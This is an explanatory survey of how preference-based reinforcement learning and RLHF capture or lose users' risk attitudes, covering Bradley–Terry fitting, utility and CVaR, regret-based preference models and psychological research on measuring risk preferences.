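# Representing user risk attitudes in preference-based reinforcement learning

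## How agents learn from preferences, and what a risk attitude is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, and a reward function gives that step a numerical score. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training changes the policy to make the total reward as high as possible on average.

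For many tasks, nobody can write down a good reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and simple definitions often lead to behaviour that scores well but satisfies nobody. People can usually recognise good behaviour even when they cannot define or demonstrate it, and preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) relies on this. A user compares examples of behaviour in pairs and picks the better one each time, a learning procedure fits a reward function to these choices, and the agent trains on the fitted rewards.

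Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) to two research groups that introduced it independently in 2011. The better-known term, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came later, and researchers use the two terms loosely. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the wider category, which also includes learning from corrections, numerical ratings and natural language. For questions of risk, it is enough to use RLHF in a narrower sense, to mean PbRL in which people make the comparisons.

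Users differ in how much uncertainty they will tolerate. For example, someone might prefer a slow road with a predictable arrival time to one that is faster on average but occasionally has delays of several hours. An agent that learns from this person's choices should also take the slow road. Risk alignment means that an agent takes the risks its user would want it to take. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) does not guarantee risk alignment.

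### From comparisons to a policy

A trajectory is one realised sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a continuous part of one. The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it:

R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here τ is the trajectory, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards (γ = 1 means no discounting). The reward r is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action.

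In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, which later researchers often cite as the founding example of RLHF, the agent first acts under its current policy. Software then takes pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a user as video clips of one to two seconds. The user marks one clip as better, marks the two as equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the pair is discarded. To make good use of the user's time, the researchers trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which those models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

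Fitting the reward requires an assumption about how choices arise from values. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write R̂(σ) for the estimated return of segment σ. The probability that the user prefers σ¹ to σ² is then

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp R̂(σ¹) / [exp R̂(σ¹) + exp R̂(σ²)] = 1 / [1 + exp(R̂(σ²) − R̂(σ¹))]

The log-odds of choosing one segment over another equal the difference in their estimated returns. A more general version multiplies this difference by a constant, which the scale of the reward can absorb. If the two returns are equal, each segment has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one return is higher by 1, that segment's chance is 73%, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and more than 99% for a difference of 5.

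The fit chooses the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable, which is the principle of maximum likelihood. In practice this means minimising the cross-entropy loss

L(r̂) = − Σ [ μ(1) log P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ(2) log P(σ² ≻ σ¹) ]

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons, and μ(1) and μ(2) record the answer: 1 and 0 for a clear choice of the first segment, one half each for a tie. If the user picks a segment to which the model gave 88%, the answer adds about 0.13 to the loss. If the user picks the other one, it adds about 2.13, and the optimiser moves the rewards accordingly.

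Several smaller choices in the fit are also assumptions about the user. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other. Without this assumption, the formula would give a single careless click on the worse of two clips 10 points apart a probability of about one in 22,000, and fitting that click would badly distort the learned rewards. They also did not discount rewards within a clip, which assumes that the user does not care when in the clip things happen. Because the formula uses only differences between returns, adding the same constant to every clip's return does not change its predictions, so they normalized the learned rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before training on them.

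What remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected learned return,

J(π) = E[ R̂(τ) ], with τ drawn by running π in the environment,

and Christiano and colleagues note that any algorithm suited to the domain can do the job. They used two standard ones, advantage actor-critic for Atari games and trust region policy optimisation for simulated robots. Acting, asking and fitting all ran side by side, so that new behaviour kept producing new questions. This mattered. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent in the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and the rallies went on more or less for ever.

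The experiments succeeded by their own measure, which in the benchmark tasks was average reward on each task's original reward function. About 700 comparisons were enough to come close to conventional training on simulated robotics tasks, and a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, given in under an hour. Many runs also used a synthetic user, a program that answered every question by checking which segment earned more of the original reward. These results show how well the procedure recovers average performance, but the experiments could not measure whether the agents took the chances that the human contractors would have taken.

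### How present practice differs

The most prominent use of RLHF today is in language models, and there the procedure has changed shape. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the differences. The "action" is a complete response to a prompt, the reward model grades the response as a whole, and discounting disappears. In the standard setup there are no state transitions either, because the response does not determine the next prompt. Training starts from a capable pretrained model, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from it:

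maximise E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

for prompt x and response y, where KL is a measure of the distance between the new policy and the starting model π_ref, and β sets how much that distance costs.

Some methods, which Lambert calls direct alignment algorithms, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs. Much recent training also uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks an answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and no user states a preference. By 2026, preference training had become one part of a multi-stage process, and some developers train several specialist models and then distil them into one.

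Two features that matter for risk have not changed since 2017: the Bradley–Terry model is still a standard way to turn comparisons into rewards, and the reward term in the objective above is still an expectation. But in a game or on a road, much of the randomness comes from the environment, whereas in a single exchange with a language model it comes mostly from the model's sampling of words, so the same prompt can produce a good response or a terrible one.

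### Lotteries, utility and the price of risk

In a random environment, a policy determines only how likely each trajectory is. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, so a policy is a lottery over trajectories. A user's risk attitude is how their ranking of lotteries compares with a ranking by the expected amount of some stated quantity, such as money.

In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate (2024), *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, a delivery agent chooses between two routes. The safe route pays 5, and the risky route pays 11 or 0 with equal chance. The risky route's expected payment is 5.5, so anyone who cares only about average money would take it, but many sensible people would choose the safe route.

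Economists describe such people with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the expected value of the numbers ranks lotteries as the person does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms of consistency has a function of this kind. Risk aversion shows up in its shape. A function u is concave if the utility of an average is at least the average of the utilities:

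u(p·x + (1 − p)·y) ≥ p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y), for any amounts x and y and any probability p

When a person's utility curve for money is concave, each extra unit of money is worth no more to them than the one before it, and when the curve is strictly concave, each extra unit is worth less. A person with a straight-line utility curve is risk-neutral in money, and a person whose curve bends upwards is risk-seeking. Skalse and Abate point out that most people would take 900,000 dollars for certain over an even chance of 2 million, because 2 million is better than 900,000 but less than twice as good.

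Suppose the user of the delivery agent has square-root utility. The safe route has a utility of √5, about 2.24. The risky route has an expected utility of half of √11 plus half of √0, about 1.66. The user therefore prefers the safe route by a wide margin.

Utility has no natural unit, so it helps to convert it back into money. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the guaranteed amount that the user values as much as the lottery itself. For the risky route, it is 1.66 squared, or 2.75. The risk premium is the expected payment minus the certainty equivalent, here 5.5 − 2.75 = 2.75. The two amounts are equal here because of the square-root utility function and the even chance of receiving nothing, but they usually differ. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes the risk premium as the most income a person would give up to be rid of the risk, and Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion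 in the Small and in the Large*, also calls it the insurance premium.

A slight curve in the utility function is enough to change the decision. If utility is money raised to some power, the user switches to the safe route once the power falls below about 0.88. Over this range, a curve with that power is hard to tell from a straight line on a graph. With logarithmic utility, another standard choice, the user refuses the risky route however large the upper prize is, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

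Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from finance and measures risk without a utility function. It is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the risky route's cases all yield 0, so its CVaR is 0. The safe route yields 5 in every case, so its CVaR is 5 at every α. At α = 1, CVaR covers all cases and equals the ordinary mean.

| Measure | Safe route | Risky route | Better route |
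|---|---|---|---|
| Expected money | 5 | 5.5 | Risky |
| Expected square-root utility | 2.24 | 1.66 | Safe |
| Certainty equivalent (square root) | 5 | 2.75 | Safe |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 5 | 0 | Safe |

Utility and CVaR agree in the table, but they represent different risk attitudes. If the upper prize rises from 11 to anything above 20, the square-root user switches to the risky route. The CVaR at α = 0.5 stays at 0 however large the prize becomes, because it ignores good outcomes. An agent built on one of these attitudes will therefore eventually make choices that a user with the other doesn't want.

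*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) classifies models of risk by whether they transform the rewards, the probabilities, or both. Expected utility transforms the rewards, while CVaR in effect transforms the probabilities by giving all the weight to the worst cases. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's descriptive account of human choice, transforms both, and it fits the finding that the same person can avoid risk in one situation and seek it in another. Real users may therefore have no single concave utility curve for an agent to learn. Square-root utility is a simple test case and should not be taken as a description of real users.

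### What "risk-neutral" means

Researchers commonly call standard reinforcement learning risk-neutral. Shen and colleagues define a risk-neutral rule as one that selects the alternative with the highest expected reward, which is what standard algorithms aim to do. An agent that maximises J(π) is risk-neutral with respect to the learned return R̂, so it is indifferent between a sure learned return of 2 and an even chance of 4 or 0. Whether it is also risk-neutral about money depends on how R̂ relates to money.

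With the same algorithm, the delivery agent takes the risky route if the learned return equals the payment and the safe route if the learned return equals the square root of the payment. It takes the safe route when the learned return for a payment of 5 is more than halfway from the return for 0 to the return for 11. The return for 5 is 45% of the way up when returns equal payments, and 67% when they equal the square roots of payments. An expected-return maximiser is risk-averse in money whenever its learned return is concave in money.

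If a user satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the learned return matches their utility function, the return already contains their whole risk attitude, so maximising its expectation is sound in principle. Making the training objective more cautious would count that attitude twice. For instance, with an upper prize of 30, the square-root user prefers the risky route, but an agent that learned the square root correctly and then maximised the CVaR of its learned return at α = 0.5 would reject it.

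A learned return can rank every outcome correctly and still misrank a gamble. Money and its square root both rank 11 above 5 and 5 above 0, but they lead to different choices of route. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates a user's preferences when the user prefers whichever segment has the higher total. They then require the agent to collect a high total, although their definition covers finished segments and does not mention lotteries. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that the reward function is fitted to predict comparisons but the agent uses it for something else, and that this mismatch can produce suboptimal policies. In the delivery example, the mismatch is the missing curvature.

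The curvature can be lost in four places. First, the questions may not reveal it, because a user who compares only finished trajectories never chooses between a certain 5 and the gamble, and the answers may not show how far up the scale 5 belongs. Second, the reward function may be unable to represent it, because rewards that accumulate step by step cannot take every shape as a function of total money, a limit that Skalse and Abate prove for Markovian rewards. Third, the assumed model of how users choose may be wrong. If people's answers follow a rule other than the Bradley–Terry formula, such as one that exaggerates small probabilities, the fitted rewards will misrepresent the discrepancy as a difference in value. Fourth, the reinforcement learning algorithm may settle on a policy that takes more or less risk than the learned return calls for, even when that return is correct.

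## What comparisons between trajectories reveal about risk

The delivery agent's user compares clips of finished trips, in which the van has collected 5, 11 or nothing. If they make no mistakes, a risk-neutral user and the square-root user give the same answers, because both rank the three payments in the same order. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart, since there are only three pairs of payments to compare.

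Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove a formal version of this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Their agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky action that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The risky action is better on average only if the win is worth more than 10. But error-free comparisons give the same answers whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so even with unlimited data, a learner could infer 9 when the true value is 11, and its agent would then wrongly choose the safe action. In utility theory, comparisons of outcomes give an ordinal utility function, which only ranks outcomes, while choices under risk require a cardinal one, in which the sizes of the gaps between outcomes also matter.

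Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compared many kinds of data that a learner might use. Most of them determine the reward well enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when the environment is random. (In a deterministic environment the order of outcomes is enough, as a later section shows.)

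### Mistakes as a measure of strength

Real users are inconsistent, and under the Bradley–Terry model they are more inconsistent when two options are closer in utility. With a constant of 1, a user with linear utility prefers 11 to 5 with probability 0.998 and 5 to 0 with probability 0.993. For the square-root user, the probabilities are 0.747 and 0.903. This user makes more mistakes when comparing 11 with 5 because going from 5 to 11 adds only 1.08 units of utility, while going from 0 to 5 adds 2.24.

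A learner can recover reward differences from these frequencies by taking their log-odds, which are 1.08 for 0.747 and 2.24 for 0.903. The fitted reward therefore has the same curvature as the square root, and the agent takes the safe route. For an even gamble between 0 and 11, the safe route has the higher expected fitted reward whenever the user chooses 5 over 0 more consistently than 11 over 5. The Bradley–Terry constant doesn't affect this because it scales both reward differences equally.

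Skalse and colleagues prove that if answers follow the formula exactly and the learner sees every pair of segments infinitely often, the answers determine the reward of every possible transition. Noisy answers of this kind therefore contain more information than perfect ones. They warn that the result relies heavily on the precise form of the noise and on unlimited data.

The amount of data needed is a serious obstacle. The linear user picks 0 over 5 about once in 150 answers and 5 over 11 about once in 400. By a standard sample-size calculation, a learner would need about 4,000 answers to each question to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, which mistake is rarer. For the square-root user, it would need only about 90 answers to each. If a user makes no mistakes, the maximum-likelihood fit has no finite solution, because widening the gaps between rewards always improves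 the fit. The final spacing then depends on when training stops or how strongly the learner penalises large rewards, neither of which is related to the user.

### Whether answer noise tracks utility

All of this assumes that people make mistakes because two outcomes are close in value to them, but they may make mistakes for other reasons. A user who reads the payments on a screen will pick 11 over 5 every time, however risk-averse they are. A user who has to judge from video may often confuse a full van with a half-full one but always recognise an empty one. This user could be risk-neutral and still produce the square-root pattern of answers, and the agent would learn to be more cautious than the user is.

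Whitfill and Slocum (2025) raise this objection for language models in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. In one of their examples, two responses differ only by an obvious spelling error. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. People would almost always choose the better response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Preference datasets also usually contain only one judgment for each pair, so the learner cannot observe how often people would disagree.

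To measure strength of preference directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with a mean squared error 55.92% lower than a model trained on ordinary choices. This suggests that choices leave out information about strength, although the model trained on amounts had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of label. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley–Terry model implies a logistic distribution of stated amounts, and the amounts they collected do not follow one. This is weaker evidence, because the Bradley–Terry model describes the noise in answers about a given pair and does not specify how values vary from pair to pair.

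Magnitudes can also enter a learned reward without noise, through the way a neural network generalises between similar items. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) simulated users with known utility functions, trained a small network on 50 comparisons at a time, and measured the correlation between the true and fitted sizes of utility gaps, where 0 means no relation and 1 is perfect. The Bradley–Terry fit reached 0.53 both when the simulated answers followed the Bradley–Terry formula and when they contained no mistakes. The partial recovery of gap sizes therefore seems to come mostly from generalisation. If so, part of any risk attitude in a fitted reward reflects the shape of functions that the network learns easily.

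Kaufmann and colleagues also tested response times as a signal, since people tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. ResponseRank sorts each annotator's comparisons by response time and fits larger utility gaps to the faster answers. This raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.68 in the simulation with Bradley–Terry noise, and from 0.50 to 0.56 in one built on a psychological model of decision times. Both simulations generated response times that depended on utility, so the results show that the method can use such a signal, but not how strong the signal is in real users.

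Other researchers have responded to the problem in opposite ways. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) presents a statistical model for graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better", that predicts the grade to within one level about 85% of the time on held-out data. *GOPO* (2026) trains language models only on the ranking of responses, based on the view that learned rewards often get the direction of a preference right but its size wrong. This keeps errors in size out of training, but it also discards any accurate information about how bad the worst response is.

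Even a perfect measure of preference strength might not reveal a risk attitude. The square-root user should say they would pay 5 to move from a payment of 0 to one of 5, and 6 to move from 5 to 11. These amounts increase linearly with the payment, so they don't show the user's risk aversion. Whitfill and Slocum assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to a labeller, which is reasonable for small improvements to text but rules out the curvature in utility that represents risk aversion. Graded answers avoid the money scale but still require the assumption that a strongly felt preference corresponds to a large gap in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which economists define by choices between lotteries.

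### Lucky outcomes

A clip of a risky action that happened to succeed looks better than a clip of a safe action. Knox and colleagues give the example of buying a lottery ticket, which is usually a poor decision, even though a clip in which the ticket wins has an excellent outcome.

How much harm this does depends on whether the reward model can observe the payment. If it can assign different rewards to payments of 11 and 0, lucky and unlucky clips receive different values, and the agent averages over them during training. If the state does not record the payment, the reward model can only assign a value to the choice of route, and that value depends on how often clips of the route win their comparisons.

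A route that yields 6 nine times in ten and loses 100 the rest of the time has an average outcome of −4.6, far below the safe route's 5. But its clips beat the safe clip in 90% of comparisons, so a reward model whose only input is the choice of route would score it about 2.2 units above the safe one. The size of the loss has no effect, because losing a comparison by 1 counts the same as losing it by 100. Small datasets add another problem, even for a reward model whose input includes the outcomes, because there is a 35% chance that none of ten clips of this route shows the loss.

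Short clips can also end before the consequences occur. Knox and colleagues describe two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the second clip, but the first has the higher total reward because the scrape carries a penalty and the crash has not yet happened.

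### Judging outcomes and judging decisions

Knox and colleagues call the usual assumption the partial-return model: people compare the sums of rewards within the two segments. They propose that people instead compare regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available ones. For a segment σ,

regret(σ) = Σ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where V*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The probability that the user prefers σ¹ is then

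P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = 1 / [1 + exp(regret(σ¹) − regret(σ²))]

Regret does not depend on luck, because Q* averages over everything that could have followed the action. If we measure returns in each user's own utility, the risky route has zero regret for the linear user, and the safe route has a regret of 0.5. For the square-root user, the safe route has zero regret and the risky route has a regret of 0.58. The table gives the probability that each user prefers a clip of the risky route to a clip of the safe route.

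| Risky clip | Basis of judgement | Linear user | Square-root user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid 11 | Partial return | 0.998 | 0.747 |
| Paid 0 | Partial return | 0.007 | 0.097 |
| Paid 11 | Regret | 0.622 | 0.359 |
| Paid 0 | Regret | 0.622 | 0.359 |

Users who judge clips by regret disagree about which is better, so their risk attitudes would show even in error-free answers. In effect, they compare lotteries, although they see only single outcomes. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based answers, with or without noise, are enough to identify the optimal policies.

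The regret model makes the strong assumptions that users can recognise the best decision, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task, and that they disregard lucky results. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

Their human data support the regret model in one respect. They taught subjects a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with 50 dollars for reaching the destination and a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep. After filtering, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. The regret model predicted these with a mean cross-entropy loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a 50/50 guess. This shows that people consider where a segment starts and where it leads. But no move involved chance, and the instructions told subjects to maximise the vehicle's financial outcome, so the experiment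 can't show whether people disregard luck or how they feel about risk.

If people do judge by regret, the standard fit wrongly treats their answers as information about reward. The answers describe the advantage of each action, which is its regret with the sign reversed. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. In the delivery example, the error is harmless at first, since the square-root user's answers give the safe route the higher value and the agent takes it. If the upper prize later rises to 30, the user would switch to the risky route, but the agent would keep to the safe one because it learned only how the safe route compared with the old gamble, without a separate value for each payment.

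### Beliefs about the agent

The regret model also assumes that the user imagines a perfect agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver. But if the trained agent will be a poor driver, a user who wants it to arrive safely should prefer the longer road, even after watching a clip in which the car passed the cliff without trouble.

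Their belief-based model replaces the optimal policy in the regret formula with the policy that the user expects the agent to follow after training. They define the ideal belief as one that leads to the best policy obtainable from a given set of questions. If the user's estimate of the value of one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ, then

J(trained policy) ≥ J(best obtainable policy) − δ / (1 − γ)

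where J is expected return under the true reward. At γ = 0.99, an error of 1 could cost up to 100 units of return. With several errors, the largest one takes the place of δ. The proof assumes single-step clips, noiseless answers and a policy that obeys every answer, so the bound applies to a simplified version of RLHF.

Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea with synthetic users in a 7 × 7 grid with a goal and two cliff cells. They made the agent act at random a fraction of the time and varied what the synthetic user assumed that fraction to be. When half of the agent's actions were random, a user who expected perfect control produced an average return of −8.45, and a user with the correct belief produced −7.36. The correct belief gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. At the fourth, where 10% of actions were random, a user who expected perfect control produced a higher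 return than one with the correct belief, 3.11 against 1.47.

They also ran an experiment with people, using clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, a second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group watched no video. Everyone then answered 15 questions, each comparing a faster clip with a more cautious one, both showing legal driving along the same path. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. The researchers analysed 46 from each group, using only the answers given with extreme confidence.

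People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 (0 means no difference between groups and 1 means complete separation). People who saw no video did not differ significantly from either group.

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should have had similar attitudes to risk, but their answers to the comparisons differed. A learner that treats every cautious answer as risk aversion would wrongly model distrust of the car as a lasting preference. If the car's driving later improved, it would still be more cautious than the user wanted.

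### Changing the question

If people can judge either outcomes or decisions, a designer can try to influence which they judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, revised April 2026) tests three ways of doing this in the delivery game.

In the first experiment, the interface displayed each segment's partial return or its regret. Both displays moved answers towards the corresponding model (p < 0.01, with 39 to 43 people per condition). A real system could not do this, because it would need to know the reward function already. In the second experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities. This also worked for both quantities, with 10 people per condition. When people then moved to a different game, only the partial-return training carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had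 tired the participants.

The third experiment changed only the wording of the question, with nine people per condition. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly shift them towards regret, although subjects in the control groups already tended to judge by regret.

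None of these experiments involved chance, so the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random location. They tested two questions against a control, again with 10 people per condition. The decision-making question was meant to make people judge by regret. The other question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make them consider where the vehicle ended up, including good and bad luck. Neither question shifted answers significantly towards its intended model, and the second shifted them significantly towards regret instead. With so few people, this is weak evidence on whether wording can reliably separate decisions from luck.

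Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not model risk aversion, and they defined regret using expected reward. Training a risk-averse person to calculate regret in expected money would teach that person to answer as if they were risk-neutral, which is another difficulty for risk alignment. People asked about "better decision-making" can still apply their own standard.

The researchers also suggest asking both outcome questions and decision questions. With a lottery ticket, the answer to an outcome question shows that winning is better than losing, and the answer to a decision question shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. For the delivery agent, outcome questions would show how the three payments rank, and decision questions would show whether the gamble is worth taking.

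### Comparing lotteries directly

A more direct approach is to ask whether the user prefers 5 for certain or an even chance of 11 or 0. One error-free answer distinguishes the linear user from the square-root user. Varying the upper prize gives a finer measurement, because the linear user switches to the gamble when the prize passes 10 and the square-root user switches when it passes 20. If the switching point lies between 10 and 42, five answers can locate it to within 1, because each answer can halve the range. The switching point only shows how the user values 5 relative to 0 and that prize, so other lotteries are needed to measure how the user values other outcomes.

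Skalse and colleagues prove that if a user ranks lotteries over trajectories by their expected return, the complete ranking determines those returns up to a change of scale and a constant shift. Neither change affects which lottery is better, so the ranking in principle contains everything an agent needs in that environment. Unlike the result for noisy comparisons, this one does not depend on how people make mistakes. It assumes that step-by-step rewards can express the user's utility, and it is a mathematical result without an experiment on people.

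Video can present a lottery too. The user would compare two sets of rollouts, which are repeated runs that start in the same state with the same action. The fitting procedure needs one change, which is to replace the return of a clip with the average learned return of a set:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [1 + exp(mean R̂ over B − mean R̂ over A)]

If a user prefers a set of safe runs to a mix of large wins and failures, that preference makes the learned returns more concave.

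Showing the user several clips on each side of a comparison takes more time. If each clip lasts 1.5 seconds and the user watches them one after another, 700 comparisons take 35 minutes with one clip on each side and almost six hours with ten. Someone also has to produce the rollouts, which is easy in a simulator that can return to an earlier state but much harder with a real vehicle.

Rare accidents require even more clips. If an action leads to a crash 1% of the time, a set of 20 clips has an 82% chance of showing no crash. The set needs 299 clips to have a 95% chance of showing at least one, which is more than seven minutes of video for one side of one question. A written description can include the 1% in one line, but somebody has to know the probability first, and people's answers to questions about stated probabilities are not always stable.

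## Asking users about risk, and how far an agent should follow the answers

Economists usually measure a person's risk attitude by offering lotteries with stated probabilities. Psychologists more often ask people how willing they are to take risks, or count the risks they already take. These methods often give different results for the same person, so a designer who wants an agent to match its user's risk attitude must decide which answers to trust and whether the agent should copy everything in them, including possible mistakes.

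### A price list

A price list is a table of choices in which one option gets better from row to row. *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) used one in home interviews with 450 adults in Germany. Each of its 20 rows offered a choice between a safe payment and the same lottery, an even chance of 300 euros or nothing. The safe payment rose in steps of 10 euros, from 0 in the first row to 190 in the last. A random draw selected one row, and each person had a one-in-seven chance of being paid according to their choice in that row.

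In the ninth row, you choose between 80 euros for certain and an even chance of 300 euros or nothing. A risk-neutral person takes the lottery, which pays 150 euros on average. Someone with square-root utility takes the 80 euros, because the lottery's certainty equivalent is (½ × √300)², or 75 euros. This person would have chosen the lottery one row earlier, where the safe amount was 70 euros. If utility is money raised to some power, switching between those two rows puts the power between 0.48 and 0.52.

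By this measure, 78% of the Germans were risk-averse, about 13% were risk-neutral and 9% were risk-seeking. The layout of the list affects these figures. Fifteen of the 20 safe payments are below 150, so a person who picked a switching row at random would have a 75% chance of counting as risk-averse. The respondents' choices matched what they had said about themselves earlier in the interview, so they were not all guessing, but the 78% alone doesn't show how much of their caution was real.

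*The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) reports a related problem in two large datasets. People with better numeracy and working memory described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. Behavioural tasks showed no such link on average, but results varied widely between tasks, and how each task laid out its choices helped explain the variation.

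People's answers also depend on whether the money is real. In a 2002 experiment, Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people avoided more risk when they would actually receive the payoffs. With real payoffs they also became more cautious as the stakes rose, which did not happen with imaginary ones. A user setting up an assistant would normally answer questions about imaginary payoffs, so the answers may understate how cautious they would be with their own money.

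### Self-reports and real behaviour

Dohmen and colleagues also analysed a survey of 22,019 people in Germany, which asked how willing they were to take risks in general, on a scale from 0 to 10. The most common answer was 5, and about 7% chose 0. The 450 people who completed the price list had answered the same question, and those who gave higher numbers tended to require larger safe payments.

Five more survey questions asked about driving, money, sport and leisure, health, and career. Answers to the six questions typically correlated at around 0.5. Dohmen and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that accounts for the most variation between people. One component explained about 60% of the variation, which they took as consistent with a single underlying trait.

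The 60% figure describes agreement among self-reports and does not show that different methods agree. It mostly restates the correlations between the questions, since any six questions that all correlate with one another at 0.52 will produce (1 + 5 × 0.52) / 6 = 0.60. The questions also shared their wording and scale, so some of the agreement may come from people's habits in using a scale.

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) directly tested whether different methods of measuring risk preference agree. The study gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Twenty-two of the measures were self-reports of attitude, nine came from behavioural tasks such as lottery choices, and eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The table shows the average correlation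 between two measures, after adjustment for age, sex and study centre.

| | Self-reports | Behavioural tasks | Frequency of risky activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Frequency of risky activities | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The behavioural tasks barely agreed even with one another. When Frey and colleagues ranked participants on each task and averaged the ranks, the result was almost what random ranking would have produced. A user could therefore appear cautious on a price list but not on another lottery task.

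Frey and colleagues did find a general factor of risk preference, which came mainly from the self-reports and also related to the frequency measures. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, this factor captured 61% of the explained variance. That percentage excludes variation the statistical model could not explain, so its closeness to the earlier 60% is a coincidence. Among the 109 people who repeated the tests after six months, the factor had a retest reliability of 0.85 (1 would mean perfect stability), higher than that of the behavioural measures. In a much larger review, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. Stability differed widely both between and within types of measure, and also varied with area of life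 and age.

Self-reported risk attitudes also correlate with what people do outside the interview. Dohmen and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in willingness to take financial risks was associated with a 34% higher probability that the household owned shares. The same increase in willingness to take career risks was associated with a 43% higher probability of being self-employed. The general risk question predicted all four behaviours they examined, but the question about a particular area of life was usually the best predictor of behaviour in that area. A hypothetical investment question predicted share ownership but not smoking or self-employment. Respondents reported their own behaviour, so these links are weaker evidence than records would be.

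A serious drawback of self-reports is that a designer cannot tell from an answer of "3 out of 10" whether the delivery agent should take a certain reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing. A price list gives an exact trade-off between risk and reward, but a different list might give a different one.

### Fitting an agent to one user

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, apply this evidence to AI agents that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. They wrote the report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, with a grant from OpenAI. The report contains no experiments on agents, and its recommendations are based on the research on people and on philosophical argument.

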